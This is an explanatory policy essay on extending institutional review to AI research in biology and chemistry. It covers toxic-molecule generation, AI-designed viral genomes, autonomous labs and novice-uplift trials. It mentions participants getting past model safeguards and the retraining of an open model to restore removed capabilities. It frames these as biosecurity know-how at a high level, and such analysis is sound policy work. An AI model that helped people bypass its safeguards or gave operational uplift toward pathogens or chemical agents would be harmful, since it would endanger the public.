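# Should AI research in biology and chemistry face institutional review like research on human subjects?

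## What is the proposal, and what does an institutional review board do?

An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that must approve research on human subjects in the United States before it starts. Most other countries call the equivalent body a research ethics committee. Both exist to protect the people whom researchers study. Some researchers, institutes and politicians now want a similar committee to review population risk as well, meaning the risk that research creates for people who take no part in it. That risk could be large in research that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to biology and chemistry, because a model that helps design a medicine might also help someone design a pathogen or a nerve agent.

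The present rules leave a gap. A psychologist with a federal grant who wants to ask twelve-year-olds about their sleep needs a board's approval first. A computer scientist at the same university who wants to train a model that generates viral genomes usually does not, because the project has no human subjects. The psychologist's subjects are children, and the current federal regulations (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*) exempt many surveys of adult students but not surveys of children. Most machine learning research also needs no approval. According to *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, boards typically review a project when people annotate its data or serve as its subjects, and they rarely review the research's wider effects on society.

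### Where the boards came from

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces the earliest formal committees to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where they reviewed high-risk studies in fields such as cancer before the Second World War. The public system grew later out of scandal. After the war, American judges at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, and in 1947 they set out ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code, the first of which makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and later editions require researchers to submit their plan to an independent committee before a study begins. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described a series of medical experiments that had put patients at undue risk, mostly without their knowledge.

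The Tuskegee study led the United States to turn principle into law. For forty years, researchers from the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in poor Black men in Alabama without treating them and without any outside evaluation of the study. The scandal led to a national commission, which produced the Belmont Report in 1979, based on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. The report had no legal force of its own. The Common Rule provided that force through a federal regulation that defines human-subjects research and sets out what IRBs must weigh. The government issued the rule in 1991, amended it in 2005 and thoroughly rewrote it in 2017, according to the *Annotated Comparison of the Pre-2018 Common Rule with the Revised Common Rule* from the Department of Health and Human Services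 (HHS). By Jordan's count, 11,913 IRBs had registered with the federal government by September 2019.

In all of these scandals, the victims were the people under study. The scandals shaped the rule, and its definitions still focus on research subjects.

### How a board reviews a study

A board first has to decide whether a project is research on human subjects. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if an investigator gathers information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with them and then uses what was gathered. A person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that identify them.

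A viral genome is not information about a living individual, and neither is a table of toxic molecules, so a project that trains a model on such data is normally excluded from IRB review before anyone has weighed its risks. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write in *ESR* that the IRB at Stanford, their own university, does not regard a study as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm and not human behaviour. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* follows the same logic. ("Super Intelligence" is the term an executive order has federal agencies use in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) An AI study needs IRB review if it meets the Common Rule definition or the separate Food and Drug Administration definition, which can cover human data even after researchers have removed the identities.

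AI research on medical records or social media posts is closer to human subjects research because the data come from people, but much of it also falls outside institutional review. An advisory committee to HHS observed that reusing data gathered for another purpose is often exempt. PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics, adds in *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* that commercial companies collect and own much of the data, which leaves many of these datasets unregulated.

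A study with human subjects may still be exempt if it falls into one of eight categories listed in the Common Rule. These include ordinary classroom research, surveys that record adults' answers anonymously, harmless tasks such as playing an online game, and taste tests of wholesome food. A few of the exemptions apply only if a board does a limited check, for instance on how the researchers will protect privacy.

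The next level up, expedited review, is open to studies that are on a list published by HHS and carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological exam. The board's chair, or an experienced member the chair picks, can review the proposal without a meeting and either approve it or require changes. Only the full board can reject it. The sleep survey would probably get expedited review.

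Everything else goes to full review at a meeting. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. Research ethics committees in Britain divide their work similarly. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025), an account of how the University of Oxford re-examined its system, explains that the chair and secretariat often handle low-risk proposals, while the full committee reviews those that involve, say, deception or vulnerable participants.

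An IRB has at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. Members do not take part in decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. A board that lacks expertise in a field such as machine learning may invite a specialist to help, but the specialist cannot vote.

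To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that the choice of subjects is fair, that the researchers will seek and document informed consent and, where appropriate, that they will monitor the data for safety and protect privacy. Studies need extra safeguards for children, prisoners and others who are vulnerable to pressure. Nearly all of these requirements concern subjects. When boards weigh risks, the regulation bars them from counting the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces.

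Within that remit, the board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and federally supported work that needs its approval cannot begin without it. If the board refuses a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. Once the work begins, researchers must report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. Studies that went to the full board are reviewed again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. The board can send someone to observe the research, and it can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or a subject suffers unexpected serious harm. Jordan notes that skipping review can also lead to a charge of research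 misconduct or the loss of a publication.

### The kinds of AI research in question

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological designs. Such a tool can learn what a working protein or genome looks like from large collections of known sequences, then propose new ones, roughly as a chatbot learns from text which words tend to follow which. The output is only a string of letters. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that somebody still has to make the DNA and test it, and that many designs may have no use.

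Chemists use a similar model to design molecules. They specify the properties they want in a drug, and the model generates structures that might have them. Here too the result is a design, and a laboratory must then synthesise the molecule.

Large language models, the systems behind general chatbots, are relevant here because they can answer laboratory questions, such as how to plan an experiment or why one failed. The worry is uplift, the extra ability that access to a model gives a person compared with other sources such as the internet. A model gives little uplift if it only repeats a textbook, but much more if it coaches a novice past the mistakes that usually stop novices.

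AI agents can also take actions. The Congressional Research Service describes autonomous or "self-driving" laboratories, which can run experiments with little or no human participation. It also describes "AI scientists", which some researchers expect to come up with ideas and experiments beyond what their users asked for. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (2026) discusses this last possibility. If a system chooses its own research questions, nobody can currently be sure that people would want those questions answered, and some could lead to discoveries that threaten human life.

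Training a design tool or a molecule generator is in silico research, meaning it is done wholly on computers. A self-driving laboratory handles real organisms or chemicals, so its work is closer to what existing laboratory rules cover. This distinction matters in U.S. policy because the rules on high-risk life-sciences research that the White House released in July 2026 largely do not regulate purely computational work.

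### Dual use, accident and misuse

Much of this work is dual-use research, meaning research done for a good purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm. How much of it counts depends on the definition. Bernstein and colleagues include any risk that someone will co-opt a technology for nefarious ends, such as a government using it for mass surveillance. American policy on the life sciences has used a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". The version Jordan quotes covers life-sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could *directly* misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A committee using the wide definition would have to review a large share of computer science. With the narrow one, it would review far fewer projects, but for many of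 them it would have to debate whether the misuse would be direct, since a model is usually some steps away from a weapon.

Research can harm the public by accident or through misuse. A modified virus might escape from a laboratory, or an automated laboratory might make something more dangerous than its operators foresaw. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses the results of honest research to hurt people. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short 2025 policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, covers both when it urges lawmakers to prevent the "accidental or deliberate creation" of pathogens that could cause mass casualties worldwide.

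Accidents and misuse require different kinds of review. The risk of an accident depends mostly on what the researchers do, so a committee can reduce it by changing how they work. Misuse depends on strangers, so the committee has to consider who could obtain the model, the data or the paper. Misuse is the more obvious concern for in silico research because a computer file can't infect anyone, but accidents also become possible once a person or machine builds what the model designed.

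### Four different proposals

People use "an IRB for AI" and similar phrases to describe four different proposals, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

One proposal is to widen the remit of the committees that already review human-subjects research. The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain argues for this in *Looking before we leap* (2022), which draws on workshops with 42 members of public and private research institutions and on eight expert interviews. The institute wants research ethics committees to be able to examine the full range of risks in AI research, including effects on society, and recommends that researchers submit statements about those effects. Its examples are risks such as surveillance and discrimination, not pathogens. Kerasidou and colleagues report that a workshop of researchers and committee members at Oxford favoured a more cautious approach,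 which was to keep the existing committees and add a panel of AI specialists to advise them. The group found it much harder to say how a committee should assess wider social consequences. In the United States, the Common Rule already lets the head of a federal department apply some or all of its requirements to research that the department funds or regulates but that the rule does not otherwise cover. That power could bring a genome model before an institutional review board, but the board would still lack suitable criteria, because the existing ones are about human subjects.

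A second proposal builds on existing oversight of dangerous biology. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review laboratory work with biological hazards, and federal policy provides for a separate review of dual-use research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends that Congress extend federal dual-use oversight to in silico research and the private sector. This is much narrower than the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal. The center judged the risks of AI in biology to be low when it wrote, and it wanted rules aimed only at preventing catastrophes, so that most research could continue as before.

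Others would rather build a new committee for AI research. Jordan designed one in 2019, with at least seven members. She modelled it mainly on the biosafety committee because that also deals with science whose dangers are uncertain. Her plan covers all kinds of AI. Her examples of dual use are surveillance and military technology, and her highest risk class includes self-replicating superintelligent systems, but she does not mention models that design pathogens. At Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues set up a similar process, the Ethics and Society Review, in which a faculty panel discusses a project's risks to society with the researchers. One large AI funding programme at the university releases grant money only after researchers complete the review. Two of the review's designers, Margaret Levi and David Magnus, later argued against expanding the IRB in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss,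 Levi and colleagues, 2025). They accept that research can harm whole groups of people but describe the IRB system as already overburdened and short of resources. They prefer processes like their own that leave responsibility with the researcher.

The remaining proposal moves the decision from the institution to a national body. The legal scholar Ryan Calo suggested a Federal Robotics Commission to govern research on "software that can harm"; Jordan, who discusses the idea, doubts that a single body could cope with the number of projects. *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences* (Krauel and Frewer, 2024) suggests that it is time to consider an intergovernmental agency to monitor research in all fields. A bill from the Republican senator Rand Paul, which has come closest to becoming law, would create an independent federal board for high-risk life-sciences research.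 A Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to his office's *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025). The board would oversee the award of federal money, and the summary in The Lobby News, *Risky Research Review Act*, defines its subject as the study of "an organism, virus, or related product" that someone could misapply. It is not obvious from that wording whether a model that has only produced sequences on a screen is a "related product".

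## How could computer-based research harm people who take no part in it?

For misuse of computer-based research to injure or kill anyone, somebody must want to cause harm and choose an agent, such as a virus or a toxic chemical. That person then needs a workable design, the materials and equipment, the skill to produce enough of the agent, and a way to release it where it will reach other people. The attempt can fail at any of these steps. *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, adds that each stage between a digital design and a real threat is also an opportunity to reduce the risk.

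### Which steps AI affects

AI helps most near the start of this path. Chatbots can supply ideas and background knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest how to acquire them. Biological design tools and molecule generators do the design work itself.

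AI has a smaller role in obtaining materials, although the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders has missed some AI-designed toxic proteins. Production depends on equipment and on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and find hard to write down. A chatbot can guide a beginner through some of it, and robots can do some of the handling. None of the experiments described below goes as far as release.

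The chances of success at each step multiply, so help matters most at the steps where people usually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker without AI has a 90% chance of settling on a suitable agent, because well-known agents already exist, but only a 1% chance of producing it. A perfect design tool would raise the overall chance of success from 0.9% to at most 1%, while coaching that raised the chance of production to 2% would double the overall chance to 1.8%. But this arithmetic leaves out severity, and a new design might make a rare attack much deadlier.

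Different actors also fail at different steps. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mostly information and troubleshooting, but still lack enough expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. Insiders at a laboratory already have access and can get around checks on identity and purpose. States may gain the least in relative terms because they can already do most of the work, but even a modest gain could matter when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities.

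Honest researchers can cause an accident without most of these steps, because they already have the laboratory and the skill. The most extreme case under discussion is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Scientists fear that such organisms could evade immune systems and spread, and in December 2024 a group of them called for a moratorium on the research. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and doing so may take decades, but Chan and colleagues report that experts expect AI to help overcome some of the obstacles.

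### Toxic molecules from a drug-design model

The best-known warning from chemistry began as a thought exercise for a 2021 conference, part of a regular series the Swiss government holds on what new science could mean for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers asked a small drug-discovery company to talk about how people might misuse AI in its field. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to look for medicines and had never considered the question, so they decided to find out whether their drug-design model could also design poisons.

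In under six hours, on the company's own server, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold for predicted harmful effects. They included known chemical warfare agents, which were not in the training data. The model also predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than the known agents. The scientists made none of the molecules, so these predictions are untested, and they did not assess whether anyone could make them. The team published the work in 2022 but left out details of the approach that the journal's reviewers had been able to see.

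Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, accepted the result but thought the alarm was misplaced. He wrote that anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew the tools could serve this purpose. He thought an AI-generated chemical agent was very unlikely ever to become a practical threat. The models could not reliably tell whether a chemist could make a molecule at reasonable cost, and many promising drugs fail for the same reason. A weapon needs certain physical properties as well as toxicity. An attacker also has little reason to want a new nerve agent, because the old ones are effective enough and existing antidotes would work equally well against a new one.

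This last argument is the strongest, because a better design tool adds little if design was never the obstacle. But it applies mainly to nerve agents. Von Csefalvay conceded that antidotes for other kinds of agent are more specific to their targets, and that bad actors would be interested in a chemical they could make without internationally controlled ingredients, or one that the usual detectors would miss. He did not think the models of the time would help with either kind of chemical.

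That was in April 2022. Chan and colleagues describe two later systems, Coscientist and ChemCrow, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 planned chemical syntheses and automated equipment carried them out. These systems weaken the claim that software cannot help make a molecule, but they do not show that a novice could produce a new weapon.

Von Csefalvay also worried that the publicity would lead to rules that hamper honest chemists but not a determined, well-funded adversary. The company's scientists, by contrast, wrote that nothing in machine learning research had required them to think about misuse, and that firms that make molecules to order face few checks. Their own case would still have been hard for a committee to catch, because the hazard came from a tool for designing safer medicines, and a reviewer would have found nothing alarming in the original project's purpose.

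### Working viruses from AI-written genomes

In biology, researchers have built viruses designed by AI models. A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used two biological design tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team released the work in September 2025, and the journal *Science* published it in August 2026. The researchers used Phi X-174 as a template. This virus has 11 genes and infects only *E. coli* bacteria, and biologists have studied it for close to a century.

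Evo generated 700,000 candidate genomes, according to The New York Times (2026). Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the researchers selected nearly 300 and built 285. Sixteen of the 285, or just under 6%, produced viruses that killed bacteria. Some multiplied faster than Phi X-174 itself. A mixture of them also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, an ability that could one day help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

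The low success rate is not surprising, because a genome can look plausible letter by letter and still fail. *From prompts to genomes* explains that a virus also has to replicate, package its genome and suit its host. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the 16 working viruses had acquired mutations, so evolution had probably improved the AI's designs.

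How new the viruses are depends on the measure. According to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), each differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and the most distant could count as a new species under some definitions. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told The New York Times that they tend to be very similar to natural species and rely on the same biology.

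To guard against accidents, the researchers worked with harmless bacteria in dedicated safety cabinets and checked which bacteria the new viruses could infect. All 16 viruses grew in two related strains of *E. coli*, and none grew in the six other strains tested. To limit misuse, the developers kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data, along with similar viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi.

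Developers cannot rely on leaving data out of training to limit what a model can do once other people can retrain it. Evo 2 performed poorly in tests on proteins from human viruses, as Homeland Security News Wire notes, and Arc Institute concludes that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences". That is too strong as a general claim, because Evo 2 was released openly and other people can train it further. Chan and colleagues describe a later study that did so and partly restored what the developers had left out. The retrained model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, a much easier task than designing a working virus.

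Designing a bacteriophage is also far from designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic. Such a virus would need to replicate efficiently in people, spread between them and cause serious illness, and it might also have to evade immunity or resist treatment. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a novel human pathogen and then confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that he considers the risk lower than with ordinary chatbots, because somebody must test the designed genomes one at a time and most of them fail.

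These precautions were largely voluntary, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the team for leaving out the human viruses, but told The New York Times that researchers get no guidance on what they should do. He also raised a problem that any reviewer would face, which is that experts can recognise smallpox as dangerous but have no agreed way to judge a virus that has never existed. In an article that accompanied the *Science* paper, which Common Dreams quotes, Hanke and his colleague Thomas Inglesby wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not".

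### Laboratories with few people in them

García Ojalvo's reassurance depends on testing being slow, and automation could make it faster. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, where the results of one round of experiments determine which experiments the machines run next.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built such a system by connecting the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, a set of robots that people control remotely through software. GPT-5 designed the experiments and interpreted the data, while the robots measured out liquids and recorded the results. The companies had a harmless goal, which was to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell components instead of living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 different reactions over six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis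 cost*. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best method and a 27% higher yield. According to R&D World, the work took six months with minimal human intervention, and the cost saving was for a single fluorescent protein.

The system matters to population risk because it carried out a long cycle of trial and error, the part of laboratory work that takes the most time and patience. But comparing its 36,000 reactions with the 285 viral genomes doesn't show that a machine could now test viruses a hundred times faster. Varying the recipe for one well-understood protein is much simpler than building a virus and finding out whether it works.

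Other projects have automated steps closer to virology. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. They also describe three experiments in which a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly. They rate automated experiments as high-risk because the consequences grow with the system's autonomy, and they recommend that a person authorise any potentially dangerous step.

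For now an outsider would also need access to the robots, and a company that owns them can refuse the work. Accidents are a separate problem. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. A person at the bench may notice an experiment producing something unexpected and stop it, but an unattended system stops only if someone has programmed it to detect the problem.

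### Trials of what novices can do

The experiments so far involved experts. Researchers can test whether AI could make an untrained person dangerous, an effect called uplift, by giving AI to some novices and only the internet to others. Two early studies found little uplift. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI tested 100 people and saw at most a mild gain from GPT-4, too small to rule out chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

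Two newer trials, both published in February 2026, seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a laboratory.

| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
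|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices: 10 from non-science backgrounds, 47 with science and programming experience | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology questions and coding problems | Five practical tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| AI available | Leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Leading mid-2025 models from the same companies, without safety classifiers |
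| Result with the internet only | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Result with AI as well | Over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core tasks |

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The gain in accuracy itself was between threefold and fourfold. AI helped on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference. On three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. On questions about laboratory problems in virology, for example, the novices with AI averaged 28%, the experts 22% and the novices without AI 5%. The models often scored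 higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

The computer trial has weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and they switched between working with and without AI. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack, and a few found some of the questions online. The researchers report that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence that the safeguards were easy to get past, because people who never met a refusal would have had nothing to mention.

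In the laboratory trial, participants had to work out for themselves how to keep cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed these core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

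So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

Participants in the two trials used largely the same AI models, so differences between models can't explain why the trials disagree. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A model can often answer a test question outright, and then the novice only has to accept the answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to avoid contamination, judge by eye whether cells are healthy and notice when the model's advice is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI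 submitted their first requests sooner than people without it, but were right about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because people learn a procedure better by watching it than by reading about it.

Chan and colleagues, who reviewed both trials, conclude that uplift is real but mostly affects digital tasks, and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. The evidence supports that conclusion for mid-2025 models and the average novice, but is less reassuring about later models or unusual people. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated, and current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live human virus. Chan and colleagues add that people with some university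 biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

An attacker may also be more capable than the average novice. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, five of them without AI. However, the novices had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. None of them had to carry out the whole process, so their success does not mean that they could have made a dangerous virus on their own.

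The laboratory trial also shows how researchers currently divide the ethical questions. An institutional review board approved the protocol, which involved human participants. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risk that publication posed to everyone else, and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the advisory board. Zhang and colleagues argued in their paper that publication was justified because governments need early warning and the paper left out anything operational.

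### The probability that a study contributes to an attack

A committee would want to know how likely a project is to contribute to an attack, but nobody knows. The experiments measure what models, machines and novices can do in favourable conditions, not how many people want to cause mass harm, how many of those would turn to AI, or how many would then complete every remaining step.

Isolating the effect of one study is even harder, because that effect depends on what is already available. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology across 76 countries. Stopping one project would make little difference if an attacker could use another tool, but it could matter a great deal if the project supplied the one thing that was missing. Researchers also understand little about how a model's training data affects what it can do. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that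 it is unclear whether a model would need data on influenza to recreate the 1918 pandemic virus or could do so using data on other viruses.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for these missing facts. Before the laboratory trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers and the panel overestimated the risk here, but experts can also underestimate it, as growing cells was much easier for novices than the researchers had expected.

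Small differences between tiny probabilities would matter a great deal to a committee. If a study had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an attack that killed a million people, its expected toll would be one death, which is a serious harm for a single research project. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be a thousandth of a death, which most people would accept for a promising medicine. A committee cannot determine from any of the experiments above which figure is closer to the truth.

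## Are people exposed to research risks owed the protection that research subjects get?

Even with a reliable estimate of the danger, an institutional review board would have to leave most of it out of its decision. Under the Common Rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. The rule's only example is an effect on public policy, but building a weapon from a published design also applies knowledge gained in research, so the natural reading excludes misuse too. The board for an uplift trial judges the risk to the novices who take part. The clause does not exclude accidents, which result from the research itself.

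Deleting the clause would not require a board to review a genome model, because the research would still involve no human subjects. The clause still matters here because it rests on a view about whom research ethics should protect. Anyone who wants committees to review population risk has to show that this view is wrong, or at least too narrow.

### Where the clause came from

The national commission behind the Belmont Report proposed the clause in 1978. It wrote that an institution might still consider long-range effects when deciding whether to allow a study, and that the board could advise the institution on them. The rule includes the restriction but omits this guidance.

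About 500 people and organisations commented on HHS's draft regulations. A few found the clause unclear and wanted it removed, and a few others agreed with it. HHS (1981) adopted it, answering that boards should count only the risks and benefits that may come from conducting the research, not its possible long-range effects on public policy.

Two of the arguments that people now associate with the clause, competence and academic freedom, came up in 1981 over a different requirement in the draft, which would have had boards judge whether a study's methods suited its aims. Many commentators objected that boards lacked the scientific expertise, and some warned that such review could subvert academic freedom and stifle innovative research. HHS dropped the requirement, reasoning that peer review already assessed methods.

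Both worries also apply to misuse, since predicting what a stranger will do with a result is harder than judging a method. But the reason HHS gave for dropping the requirement does not apply, because peer reviewers routinely check methods and nobody routinely checks a computational biology project for misuse.

Fleischman, Levine and colleagues observed in *Dealing With the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* (2011) that board members often raise long-term social concerns anyway. They opposed the practice, partly because it sometimes delays or prevents research.

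Another complaint is "mission creep". Boards have taken on duties related to financial conflicts of interest, medical privacy and ethics training, and each one takes time away from protecting subjects. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, accepted that this concern is legitimate but concluded that an overloaded board is no excuse for ignoring harm to people outside the study.

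### What the government's advisers recommended

The Tuskegee syphilis study supports SACHRP's position, because it harmed people other than the men under study. From 1975 the government also made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result. The Common Rule mentions such people in one place, where it requires researchers to report to the review board any unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others". That requirement applies once a study is under way, but the criteria for approving a study mention only subjects.

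SACHRP recommended that, before approving a study, boards look for risks to non-subjects that are greater than those of daily life and try to reduce them. Boards should be able to rely on another body that has the expertise, such as a biosafety committee. To keep the task manageable, SACHRP suggested sorting risks by probability, size, foreseeability and "causal proximity", meaning how directly the harm follows from the research.

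Whether a review board should consider harm to someone outside the study depends mainly on how directly the research causes it. If a volunteer in an infection study passes the disease to a relative, the board should consider the relative's illness because it results directly from the research. If a doctor then gives the relative an unusual drug that causes a toxic reaction, that reaction is too remote for the board to consider. SACHRP treats any harm that depends on a chain of events as remote, even when someone could have foreseen it.

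An attack by a stranger who has downloaded a design tool depends on a long chain of events, so under this test it falls outside the board's work. The advisers considerably broadened protection for bystanders but did not change it for victims of misuse.

Later the same year, SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) pointed out that the rule lets a board count the benefits to everyone from the knowledge a study produces, but not the risks the study creates for everyone. This imbalance favors AI research, because its most important harms fall on groups rather than on individual subjects.

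SACHRP had bias, profiling and discrimination in mind and did not discuss weapons, but its point about lopsided accounting applies to weapons too. If reviewers count a possible future medicine in a project's favour, it is hard to see why they should ignore a possible future poison. SACHRP thought the federal government was better placed than local boards to deal with many foreseeable harms, because these reach far beyond any one institution and leaving them to each institution would produce a patchwork of protections. It asked HHS to consider risks to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. A pathogen would also spread well beyond the university where someone designed it, so the case for national rules is at least as strong for weapons.

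### The argument for protecting bystanders

The fullest discussion of the ethics took place at a federal workshop. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the protection of research subjects, summarises the workshop in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). Several speakers' points together form a four-step argument.

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people needs a justification. The law of negligence works on a similar idea. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a specialist in medical ethics, explained that people may expose others to some risk without asking them, but only if they take reasonable care, which includes considering safer ways to reach the same goal.
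2. Researchers should not be the only judges of their own justification, because they want the study to go ahead. In 1966 the US Surgeon General made Public Health Service funding for clinical research conditional on prior review by the investigator's colleagues, so that somebody else would judge the risks.
3. Bystanders bear risk without agreeing to it, and often without knowing about it or getting anything in return. Seema Shah, a lawyer and ethicist, pointed out that people who have no warning cannot take precautions.
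4. Bystanders therefore have at least as strong a claim to protection as subjects do, and that protection should include independent review. The philosopher Daniel Hausman stated the first half of this conclusion almost in those words, with the qualification "arguably".

The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman reached a similar view through gene therapy, where patients can shed the altered viruses used to treat them and expose the people around them. He told the OHRP workshop that it was difficult to see why the Belmont principles would apply only to research subjects. Respect for persons, for example, should cover someone a study exposes to a virus without their consent.

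But Kimmelman defined bystander risk as harm that comes directly from research activities, excluding harm from the knowledge they produce. The organisers limited the first half of the workshop in the same way. Their arguments therefore apply much better to a virus that escapes from an automated laboratory than to a published model that helps an attacker.

The argument extends to misuse only if we also assume that how harm reaches people makes no decisive moral difference. None of the four steps depends on how the harm occurs. Someone who dies in an attack has consented and benefited no more than someone who dies after a laboratory leak. One speaker, the philosopher Jonathan Herington, did include misuse in his account of third-party risk. He also listed gain-of-function studies, which alter a virus or other organism to give it new abilities, among research that can endanger the public without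 involving human subjects.

### How much risk is too much?

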